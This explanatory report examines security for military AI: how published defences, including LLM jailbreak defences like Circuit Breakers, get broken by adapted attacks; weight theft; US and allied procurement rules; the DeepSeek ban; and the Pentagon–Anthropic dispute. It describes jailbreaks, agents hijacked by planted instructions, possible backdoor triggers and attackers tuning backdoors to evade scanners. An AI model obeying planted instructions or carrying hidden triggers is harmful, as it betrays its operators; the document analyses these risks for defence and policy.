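The repairs failed for a related reason. A defence that its developers have just changed to stop one attack will probably stop that attack, but this is little evidence that it will stop the next one. Carlini's changes were small enough for anyone with the code to check, so readers don't have to rely on his judgement, which they might discount because he was in a dispute with Sabre's developers. One case can't show how often published defences fail, though the 2018 figure of seven in nine suggests that such failures were once common.

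Language models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences fully or substantially. Developers had often tested such defences with fixed lists of old malicious prompts, which contain no attacks designed for the new defence. The paper describes this practice as worse than the testing of image defences a decade earlier. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts a case much like Sabre, in which Schwinn and Geisler achieved a 100% success rate against both released models of a defence called Circuit Breakers. They made only three changes to an attack that the defence's developers had already used.

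### What independent testing would require

Replication requires the code, the weights, the test data and the exact settings. Getting the same number by rerunning the code is a start, but with Sabre it would only have reproduced the bug, so independent testers also have to write their own attacks.

Some quick checks can show that an evaluation isn't working. Accuracy should fall to zero when the attacker can change the input without limit, and an attack with more steps shouldn't do worse than one with fewer. Testers can also plot how the loss changes around an image to see whether the gradient can guide an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that this plot and one other existing test would have shown that another defence's evaluation was untrustworthy.

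After these checks, someone has to seriously try to break the defence. That person should know how it works, have plenty of computing time and gain nothing if it survives. *The Attacker Moves Second* also recommends human attackers, because automated attacks miss weaknesses that people find. The developers should freeze the defence before the test begins, and any later change should trigger a new test.

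The drone contractor could hire an outside team to attack its detector with patterns its own engineers have never seen. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the contractor could be 95% confident that similar attempts succeed less than about 1% of the time. It would learn much less about a cleverer attacker, who would try different kinds of attack.

Checking a defence is expensive, and researchers usually get more credit for inventing one. A military funder could change this by reserving part of each grant to pay a separate team to try to break the result. SABER already pays outsiders to attack systems, and funders could do the same for research on defences.

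### Stolen weights and stolen research

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the training without paying for the data or computers. They can also search the model for blind spots. Turek said that knowledge of an algorithm can help an attacker design physical objects that fool it.

Size gives the largest models some protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so copying it through a connection limited to 1 megabyte per second would take about 23 days. A detector with 50 million weights takes up 100 megabytes and could be copied in under two minutes.

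Research secrets include training methods, failed experiments that a rival could avoid repeating, and test reports that list a system's weaknesses. In 2024, US prosecutors accused a Google engineer of copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. They said he had pasted material into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Engineers need access to such material for their jobs, which makes theft by insiders hard to prevent.

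The research organisation RAND proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
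| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers in a routine operation | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's hackers in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND recommends keeping fewer copies of the model weights, letting fewer people read them, and hardening the software that gives access to them. It judged that its fifth security level was not yet achievable and that reaching it would take years of work, with help from governments' security agencies.

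RAND wrote mainly about frontier models in data centres. The drone contractor faces attackers at level 4 or 5 but has much less money than a frontier laboratory. Its detector also has to run outside its own premises, so an adversary that captured a ground station might get the weights without hacking anyone, unless the hardware kept them encrypted. The contractor can limit the loss by giving each customer only the model it needs and by preparing to retrain the detector after a theft.

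Section 6601 of the 2026 US defence act directs the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The Congressional Research Service says this work includes identifying vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain.

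The NSA does not appear to have publicly released the guidance that section 6601 requires, and some of it may remain classified. Before the act passed, the NSA and other agencies had published related advice. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, recommends isolating the storage of model weights, and *AI Data Security*, from May 2025, covers poisoned and altered data. The NSA's more recent advice with allies, on AI agents, addresses a different problem. Until the new guidance appears, a contractor can combine these documents with RAND's levels, but none of them specifies which level a small defence supplier must reach.

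### When a prototype becomes a product

The Pentagon's software instruction, 8430.01, excludes research in four budget categories: basic research, applied research, advanced technology development and prototypes. The exclusion ends when the software moves into acquisition or operational use. Other rules, such as those on classified information, still apply to the research.

There is a good argument for the exclusion, since most research software never reaches a soldier and a student testing an idea for a week shouldn't have to produce the records required for a finished weapon. But some checks are hard to do late. The table lists what DoW requires and what a team could still do if the drone detector started as a laboratory prototype.

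| Requirement | What the team can do when the prototype moves into use |
|---|---|
| A list of components (SBOM) | Generate one from the current code, though it may miss packages used earlier |
| A secure, automated build with provenance | Rebuild the software properly, but not recreate records of old builds |
| Security tests that imitate an attacker | Run them now on the code, the build pipeline and the running system |
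| Review of outside components, including foreign influence | Review each one and replace those that fail |
| Performance targets for the AI | Test the detector on new data before deployment |
| Record of models and datasets used to generate or test the software | Ask the researchers, who may have left or forgotten |

The pretrained model and training data need the most attention. A researcher may have chosen both for convenience three years earlier, and a backdoor could pass every test in the table. The safest course is to retrain the detector on a clean build service, using components whose origin the contractor knows. For a small detector, this may cost less than investigating the old one. For a very large model, retraining could be infeasible, and the buyer would have to decide whether to accept a model with an incomplete history.

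The team should also check who had access. Research projects accumulate shared passwords, former students' accounts and access tokens that nobody remembers creating. Revoking all of them when the project changes hands would remove one route an intruder could have opened during the research.

Keeping simple records from the start may well take less time than reconstructing them later. Suppose that keeping them takes two days per prototype, that reconstructing them takes 30 days, and that one prototype in ten goes into use. For ten prototypes, keeping records from the start would take 20 days, while reconstructing them for the one that goes into use would take 30. Keeping them from the start would take more time if fewer than one prototype in 15 went into use. This calculation understates the case for starting early because it leaves out records that nobody can reconstruct.

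A buyer in a hurry will be tempted to skip the checks at this point. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon's technology chief to support the rapid transition of research into use. Kraus also notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war" and sets up a board to remove whatever slows AI down. If a prototype already works in a demonstration, retraining its model will look like needless delay.

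### Open and restricted research

GARD released its tools to everyone. Its manager argued, according to MeriTalk, that cryptography had improved because outsiders could try to break it. SABER, by contrast, requires DARPA's approval before anyone publishes, and only people with a Secret clearance or higher can take part in its exercises.

The Sabre case supports the view of GARD's manager. Carlini could find the bug because he had the code. If a contractor had kept Sabre secret, its military customer might have relied on it until an enemy broke it. Publication also lets allies reuse a good defence without a separate agreement for every tool.

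Attackers read the same papers, though. Khilar simulated an attacker who trained a backdoor to avoid a known scanner, which shows how attackers can use a published defence to test and improve their attacks. Cryptographers accept this risk because they design systems to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except a secret key, which the owner can replace quickly. An AI detector has no such key. Once an enemy learns of a pattern that hides trucks from it, the owner has to retrain the model and update every copy in the field, and the new version may have the same weakness.

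It is therefore important to distinguish a general method from a flaw in a particular system. Publishing a new way to train robust detectors has clear benefits, and secrecy only delays an enemy who could have invented it too. A report that a certain patch stops a certain army vehicle is useful mainly to someone who wants to stop that vehicle, at least until its owner has fixed the flaw. The different rules for GARD and SABER roughly follow this distinction. But outsiders can't check SABER's results, so the programme will need reviewers with security clearances who did not take part in the exercises.

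Personnel rules involve a similar trade-off. SABER's lead researchers should be US citizens. Foreign professors and students can take part through a university only if they count as US persons, such as permanent residents, and the university must keep them away from the classified work. These rules reduce some risks. A foreign government can put pressure on a researcher whose family lives there, and a clearance investigation is easier when someone's history is in the United States. The rules do nothing about foreign hackers who break in from abroad, and little about citizens who sell secrets.

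Citizenship and clearance rules also exclude many of the best AI researchers. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at US institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those from abroad may since have become citizens or permanent residents, so the figures may overstate how many people the rules exclude. A programme that recruits only cleared citizens would still have far fewer candidates, and it would compete for them with companies that pay more.

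DARPA expects that much of SABER's research between exercises can be unclassified, which suggests a way to reduce the cost. The drone contractor could let a wide group of researchers, including foreign ones, develop and attack methods using public aerial photographs. A small cleared team would then test the best methods on the real detector with military images. That team would have to repeat the important experiments anyway, because a method that works on public photographs may fail on images from the military's cameras.

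## What do defence rules require of those who build AI?

Companies that build AI for the Pentagon must already protect the sensitive information they hold. Since September 2026, their customers have also needed evidence of what each piece of software contains and how its developers built it. Congress has ordered security rules specifically for AI, but contractors don't have to follow them until the Pentagon writes them into contracts. Allied governments also bind suppliers mainly through general security clauses, and much of what they publish about securing AI is advice.

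The table lists the main US rules. CMMC is the Pentagon's scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity.

| Rule | Who it binds | What they owe | If they fall short | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Contractors and subcontractors that handle certain unclassified information | A self-assessment or an outside certificate | They can't win the contract | In force, phasing in until 2028 |
| Instruction 8430.01, paragraph 3.5 | Pentagon organisations, which pass duties on by contract | Machine-readable evidence about their software | The software may not get permission to run | In force since 8 September 2026 |
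| Section 1512 | The Pentagon | An AI security policy and a report to Congress | No stated penalty | Due 16 June and 31 August 2026 |
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon now, AI contractors later | A security framework, then compliance with it | Depends on the future contract rules | No deadline for the framework |
| July 2026 order | The Pentagon now, contractors later | A list tracing parts and software to their origin | Contract remedies or prosecution for some deliberate misconduct | Guidance due around January 2027 |
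| AI incident reporting in the fiscal 2027 bill | The Pentagon, and possibly contractors | Reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Not settled | Not yet law |

### What CMMC certifies

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels. At Level 1, a contractor checks itself every year against 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 is for firms that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. These firms must meet 110 requirements taken from a NIST standard. Every three years, the firm either assesses itself or hires an accredited assessor, depending on the contract. A senior official at the firm must confirm each year that it still complies. Level 3 adds 24 requirements, which government assessors check.

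A firm that meets most of the Level 2 requirements can get a conditional pass, with 180 days to fix the rest. Any firm that knowingly gives a false confirmation of compliance risks a fraud case. Under the schedule the Pentagon set in 2025, outside certification at Level 2 becomes a common contract condition from 10 November 2026, and the scheme reaches full coverage two years later.

CMMC mainly aims to keep the Pentagon's information confidential. A certified contractor should be less likely to lose drone images to a thief, but the assessor would not ask whether the contractor's pretrained model contained a backdoor.

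### Evidence before software can run

Each US agency now sets its own security rules for software suppliers. The Pentagon's are in paragraph 3.5 of Instruction 8430.01, in which DoW makes "verifiable assurance" a condition for running software on its networks. Apart from research and prototypes, the paragraph covers anything that someone develops, buys or operates on the Pentagon's behalf. The Pentagon organisation responsible for a piece of software must:

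- keep an accurate SBOM that includes third-party packages and the packages those need in turn
- make sure that a secure, automated build process produces the software, along with provenance records and cryptographic evidence of who has handled each component
- run security tests that imitate an attacker, either continuously or at intervals, and track each weakness until someone fixes it
- check the software against a common set of requirements, such as limited access rights, encryption and recovery from faults
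- require vendors to report critical or actively exploited flaws within a time limit set by the Pentagon's chief information officer.

The instruction requires simulated attacks on build pipelines, code repositories and set-up scripts as well as the running application. This requirement is probably the most relevant to the recent attacks on AI packages. For example, a tester who attacked only LiteLLM's finished product would have had no reason to notice the scanner in its pipeline. The instruction also calls for periodic tests by independent government teams, partly to check the automated tools' findings.

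Reviewers must consider, among other risks, whether each outside component is still maintained, comes from a trustworthy source and has signed releases. For any "non-trivial" open-source component, they must also look at who can change the code, how carefully the project reviews contributions and how its maintainers have handled past flaws. The instruction distinguishes projects run by established foundations from those controlled by individuals or small, unaudited groups. It doesn't define "non-trivial", so two reviewers could reasonably apply the extra checks to very different sets of components.

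They must also consider foreign influence, the chance that an adversary owns, funds, contributes to or controls the project or vendor. The instruction doesn't ban a component because of this risk. An ownership check can identify a vendor backed by a hostile state, but many open-source contributors use nicknames and don't give their country. The check would not have helped with SolarWinds, because the company was American.

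It isn't clear how much of paragraph 3.5 applies to a model. The instruction defines software as programs and the recorded material needed to produce them, such as source code, algorithms and formulas. It does not list weights or training data. An official could treat the weights as part of the program, but a contractor who wants less paperwork could argue that they aren't. The separate duty to record AI models covers models used to generate or test software, so it doesn't clearly settle the question.

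Under the instruction, the official who decides whether a system may operate must consider the evidence and can refuse permission. This is the main sanction for missing evidence, and there is no fine. A Pentagon organisation that can't comply may ask for an exception and propose another approach. How strict the rule is in practice will depend heavily on how often the Pentagon grants these requests.

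### Links to CMMC and the Tailoring Guide

The instruction affects which contractors need a CMMC certificate, although it doesn't mention CMMC. It treats source code, build scripts, SBOMs and design documents for software with a specific military use as controlled technical information. This is a type of controlled unclassified information, and contractors that hold such information normally need CMMC Level 2. A firm that thought it held nothing sensitive might therefore need Level 2 because of its own SBOM.

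The instruction cites the Pentagon's AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide, from July 2025, in its rules on AI coding tools but not in paragraph 3.5. Pentagon organisations may develop proprietary software only with AI tools whose makers followed the guide's security requirements, so the guide is effectively binding on those makers. The instruction doesn't apply the guide by name to AI products such as the vehicle detector, but the official who authorises the detector could ask the contractor to follow it.

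### Sections 1512 and 1513

In section 1512 of the defence act that took effect on 18 December 2025, US Congress ordered a single AI security policy for the whole Pentagon. The policy must deal with tampering, leaked data, malicious prompts, jailbreaks, model extraction, supply-chain attacks and model files that run hidden code. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon then had to review its own practices and report to Congress on the gaps, as well as on unauthorised AI software and models from companies in "foreign countries of concern".

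Section 1513 is the provision that will eventually bind contractors. In it, the US Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to put the resulting practices into its purchasing rules. The section expressly covers weights, training data, training methods and the software used to evaluate a model, which closes the gap in the instruction's definition. The framework must address poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft.

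Security has to match the harm that would follow if someone stole the system or tampered with it. The strictest tier should give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government networks used for work such as intelligence, commanding forces and operating weapons. Congress wants the framework to put the most capable AI systems first. The drone detector is a small model and might not get priority, even though an enemy could gain a lot by blinding it. If the Pentagon ranked systems mainly by capability, a chatbot that helps write reports could get better protection than the detector.

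The new requirements will bind companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host AI. The firm that labels the drone images works for the contractor, so the requirements would bind it only if the contractor had to pass them on.

Congress also wants the framework to extend existing schemes such as CMMC where feasible. This would spare contractors a completely separate system, but CMMC assessors, who are used to checking how a firm protects information, would need new skills to judge whether a dataset was poisoned.

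Changing only the standard procurement regulations would miss many AI suppliers. The Pentagon's Instruction 8430.01 makes "Other Transactions" one of the two default ways to invite offers under its preferred process for buying software, and these flexible agreements mostly fall outside the regulations. Section 1513 allows for this, because it covers agreements as well as contracts and lets the Pentagon "take other similar action" instead of amending the regulations.

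### Whether the Pentagon met the deadlines

The policy under section 1512 and an update to Congress on section 1513 were both due on 16 June 2026. The report on the Pentagon's own practices was due on 31 August. Neither section requires the Pentagon to publish any of these, so it could have met the deadlines without making anything public.

The Pentagon's chief information officer approved Instruction 8430.01 on 31 August, eleven weeks after the section 1512 policy was due. The instruction covers AI and software security, so that policy would have been an obvious document to cite. Its references include the 2025 Tailoring Guide but no policy issued under section 1512. This makes it somewhat more likely that the policy was late, but the drafters could have finished their references before it was issued, or the Pentagon could have restricted who may see it.

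In July, *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) urged Congress to review the section 1513 update closely but did not say whether the Pentagon had delivered it. It is therefore uncertain whether the Pentagon met any of the three deadlines. Congress set no deadline for the framework itself, leaving the Pentagon to decide the timetable.

### The July 2026 order

In July 2026 President Trump issued an order that mainly concerns materials from hostile countries but also covers software. According to DefenseScoop's *Trump authorizes use of AI for defense supply chain mapping*, the Pentagon has 180 days to write guidance for prime contractors and subcontractors. Both will have to submit a bill of materials showing which parts contain which others, trace components, equipment and software back to the origin of the raw materials, assess risks, and vet their suppliers.

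The order could fill the gap that GAO found in the Pentagon's knowledge of where its chips come from. For software, the guidance will have to define "origin", because a software package, unlike a chip, has no raw materials. Its origin could be the repository, the company behind it or the country where its developers live, and for a model trained on web images, it might be millions of photographers.

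DefenseScoop describes penalties for contractors that mislead the government about their plans to reduce supply-chain weaknesses, or deliberately fail to carry them out. Contractors can submit such a plan when they want a waiver from the materials rules. These penalties do not cover an honest gap in a parts list, and the Pentagon will have to explain in its guidance how it treats one.

The Pentagon may use AI to search the lists for weak points. If it keeps them all in one place, it will need to guard them well, because a spy who copied them would learn which small supplier many weapons depend on.

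### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The House passed its version of the next defence bill on 22 July 2026. Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) reports the vote as 216 to 212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports 219 to 206. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version eight days earlier over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The two chambers still have to agree on one text before the bill can become law.

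The House version would create a programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to use. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* refers to AI systems "within the Department of Defense" and does not say whether contractors would have to file reports. This matters because if a contractor found a backdoor in a public model, other programmes using the model would need to know quickly, but the contractor might prefer to keep quiet to protect its reputation.

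The Senate Armed Services Committee's version also includes a central repository for incidents in its rules on autonomous weapons and AI. It would order security standards for AI agents.

Sections 1512 and 1513 of the House bill are unrelated to the sections with the same numbers in the current act. The bill's section 1512 is meant to get AI models onto Pentagon platforms faster, and its section 1513 would update policy on autonomous weapons.

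### Where allied rules bind

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It sets out how the ministry's own teams must manage an AI system throughout its life, covering safety, law and ethics as well as security. A supplier has to follow it only as far as its contract requires. The closest British counterpart to CMMC is a standard contract condition that sets cybersecurity requirements according to the risk of the work. Like CMMC, it applies to suppliers in general and was not designed to address poisoned models.

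The UK government's code of practice for AI cyber security, from January 2025, addresses the problems of an AI supply chain much more directly. Under the code, developers should, among other things, document their data and models, publish hashes for model components and justify any use of poorly documented ones. The code is voluntary, but a defence buyer could make parts of it binding by copying them into a contract, which would probably be quicker than writing new rules.

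In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability. These are political commitments. NATO can set conditions when it buys a system for itself, but it can't stop a member from using a national system that ignores the principles.

In France, a contractor that handles classified information must follow the government's rules on protecting defence secrets. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI only advises on AI. Its 2024 guidance on generative AI has 35 recommendations, including checking how far to trust outside software libraries and data. EU law adds little for military products, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes and the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products developed exclusively for defence. A commercial component inside the French equivalent of the drone detector might still fall under the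 Cyber Resilience Act, which requires makers to handle vulnerabilities and draw up an SBOM.

US rules therefore require more evidence about software than these allies' rules do. Most of the specific instructions on poisoned data and backdoored models are still only advice on both sides of the Atlantic, and section 1513 would make them binding only for the Pentagon's suppliers.

### The drone contractor under the US rules

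Suppose the military marks its drone frames as controlled unclassified information and the contract requires a CMMC Level 2 certificate. The contractor hires an assessor, who finds that the contractor meets 104 of the 110 requirements. If none of the six failures is in a critical area, the contractor gets a conditional pass and 180 days to fix them. The labelling firm receives the same frames, so it also needs the right CMMC level. If it can't get it, the contractor has to find another firm or label the frames itself.

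The contractor then prepares its evidence for paragraph 3.5. Its build service automatically produces the provenance record and an SBOM listing all 300 packages, but people have to review the packages. If every package gets a 20-minute basic check and the 40 most important also get a four-hour review, the work takes 260 hours, or six and a half weeks for one person. One important package has a single maintainer with no public name or country. The contractor can replace the package, or it can pin the version, read the code and explain to the customer why it accepts the risk.

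Next, a test team attacks the pipeline and finds a token that lets its holder publish new releases without a second person's approval. The contractor shortens the token's lifetime, adds an approval step and records the fix. The customer's authorising official receives the results with the SBOM and the build record.

The official also wants to know about the pretrained model. Paragraph 3.5 doesn't clearly require a list of its training images, and the university laboratory that made it doesn't have one. The official can accept the model, ask for more tests or insist on a different model with better records. The future contract rules under section 1513 might remove this choice. The file would not reveal sabotage by a labeller.

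If the official approves the detector and the contractor later retrains it for snow, the build service can produce new records with little work, and the reviewers need to look only at packages that have changed. Once the guidance for the July order is out, the contractor will also have to ask the makers of its computers where their chips come from. A small customer has little leverage over a large chip company, so the Pentagon may have to collect that information itself.

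### Critics and replies

Some critics find the rules fragmented. The drone contractor would deal with a CMMC assessor, an authorising official, a future AI framework and a supply-chain map, each with its own definitions. Section 1533 of the 2025 act also sets up a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that the team has until June 2027 to finish its method. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 120 days to update its purchasing processes so it could adopt new models quickly. It is unclear how the two efforts fit together. The team's compulsory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year, so a detector used by 40 analysts would be exempt.

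DoW tells authorising officials to accept standard evidence from approved software platforms instead of repeating the assessment, so one command could reuse the detector's file from another. The Senate's bill would make the military services run their approval process in the same way. These measures would cut repeated work inside the Pentagon, but a contractor might still have to send similar lists in different formats to the people who enforce the July order.

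The easiest complaint to document is that the rules take too long to make. Congress first called for CMMC in the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and the Pentagon finalised it in the autumn of 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). If the AI framework took equally long, it would reach contracts around the end of 2031. The House bill would create a team to work through a backlog in the same purchasing regulations (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Lawmakers also worry that the Pentagon hasn't used the flexible powers it already has.

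One reply is that hurried rules would soon be out of date. Basumallik and colleagues accept this argument for section 1533, where Congress left out fixed performance thresholds that would be hard to change later. Waiting also gives companies time to comment, which section 1513 requires the Pentagon to allow. But many contractors were unprepared for CMMC even after its long development, so extra time doesn't guarantee that they will use it to prepare. The Pentagon can also act faster when it wants to. Paragraph 3.5 took effect eight days after approval, although it will reach many contractors only as their customers change the contracts.

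Basumallik and colleagues are also concerned that the Pentagon will value speed too highly. Section 1513 requires it to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. They contrast this with a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins". An agency that has already decided delay is the greater danger may not weigh the two very carefully. The clause still has a reasonable purpose, since a safeguard that keeps a useful detector away from soldiers for a year can lead to deaths as well as financial costs.

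The burden on small firms comes largely from fixed costs. When the Pentagon wrote the CMMC rule, it estimated that a Level 2 certificate and the yearly confirmations would cost a small firm about $105,000 over three years. That is 3.5% of Pentagon income for a firm that earns $1 million a year from such work, and less than 0.1% for one that earns $50 million. The Pentagon left out the cost of the security measures themselves, reasoning that earlier contracts already required them. For a firm new to defence work, those measures could easily cost more than the certificate.

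Both Congress and the White House have responded to this complaint. Section 1513 calls for requirements tailored to what each company does, so a firm that only stores a model should not face the same rules as one that trains it. The July order directs the Pentagon to avoid placing undue burdens on small companies and newcomers. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposes grants to help small and non-traditional contractors pay for Level 2 certification. Such a grant would help the drone contractor pay its assessor, but the contractor would still need six and a half weeks of staff time to review its packages.

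## When does the supplier itself count as the risk?

The US government can exclude a company from defence work without showing that anyone has tampered with its products. This can be reasonable, because a buyer can't rule out a backdoor by testing a model and may have to decide whether it trusts the people who trained it. Congress made that decision about Chinese AI in December 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, an American company, after the two disagreed about how the military could use the company's Claude models. One court has struck down the exclusion under one of the two laws the Pentagon relied on, and another court has upheld it under the other.

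### The ban on Chinese AI

Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or from High Flyer, the investment firm behind it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ban also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. Under section 6604, the Director of National Intelligence must write guidelines requiring intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems.

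The ban applies to a model because of where it comes from, whether or not anyone has found a flaw in it. The contractor in the drone-image example therefore has another reason to ask where its pretrained model came from. If the university laboratory built that model from a Chinese one and kept no record, the contractor could be using banned AI without knowing it.

Much of the public technical evidence concerns DeepSeek. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on US frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also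 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that about 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had security flaws when the request contained nothing political. The share rose to about 27% when the request mentioned that the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tried many such phrases, so chance may have exaggerated the largest increases.

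Both studies measured weaknesses, not sabotage. An agent that obeys planted instructions will obey a criminal's as readily as a Chinese spy's, so a buyer should avoid such a model for sensitive work whether its maker is Chinese or American. To prove sabotage, an investigator would need something like a trigger that reliably caused harm, code that secretly sent data out, or evidence that someone at the company had planned it.

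The Tibet result looks most like a trigger, but it amounts to only one extra flawed program in about every 12. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the effect might be an unintended result of training it to follow the Chinese government's political line. A careful saboteur might want an effect that small, so the result doesn't rule out sabotage.

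The better argument for the ban is that a Chinese supplier could be made to plant a backdoor. Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and a buyer might not find a backdoor that was well hidden. A Chinese model would therefore be a poor choice for a weapon even if it did perfectly on CAISI's tests, and the ban would be justified even if no current DeepSeek model had a backdoor.

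### Two powers to exclude a company

If Congress has not banned a supplier, the Pentagon can still exclude it from certain contracts under 10 U.S.C. 3252 or 41 U.S.C. 4713. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
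| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | National security systems | A wider range of information technology |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | Much the same |
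| Notice | Congress gets an explanation that covers the alternatives considered | The company can normally respond first, but the agency can postpone this in an urgent case |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry left the Pentagon open to attack. In its first instructions for using the power, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists "or other hostile elements". The section doesn't let the defence secretary bar a company from other agencies or order defence contractors to stop all business with it. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment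 from the under secretary for intelligence.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

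In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomy and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomy reliably, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term.

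Around this time, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media accounts Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

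On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

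Hegseth signed the formal designations under both laws on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Pentagon organisations to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

### The Pentagon's case

A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will do what it is told, and the Pentagon argued that it could no longer be sure of this with Claude. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a four-page memorandum that a model is a "black box", so a new version could contain restrictions or flaws that nobody outside the company knew about. Michael also said that Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real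 time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is right, a military operation might have had to wait for the company's approval.

The executive's question about the operation added to this worry. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that a government lawyer told one hearing Anthropic might go from raising objections to changing the software so that it didn't work as expected. The Pentagon also argued that choosing another vendor would not be enough, since Claude could still reach its systems through subcontractors.

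The concern is about principle as well as practice. Elected leaders and Congress decide which military actions are lawful, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. He also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit.

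### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly, whereas a saboteur would hide them. It had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It also said that the limits reflected what it knew about its own models, and that the military remained in charge of military decisions.

Anthropic's technical argument was that once the Pentagon has installed Claude, the company can't change the model, switch it off or see what the military types into it. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and an update is a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. In the California case, the government did not dispute any of this and dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

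Finally, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. Michael's memorandum gave this claim some support, because he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

### The California ruling

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation under section 3252 was unlawful. She read the section as a law against covert acts by an adversary, and found that openly insisting on contract terms was unrelated to such acts. The Pentagon had not explained why a company that negotiated stubbornly would go on to commit sabotage. Its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining basis for the designation was distrust of the company.

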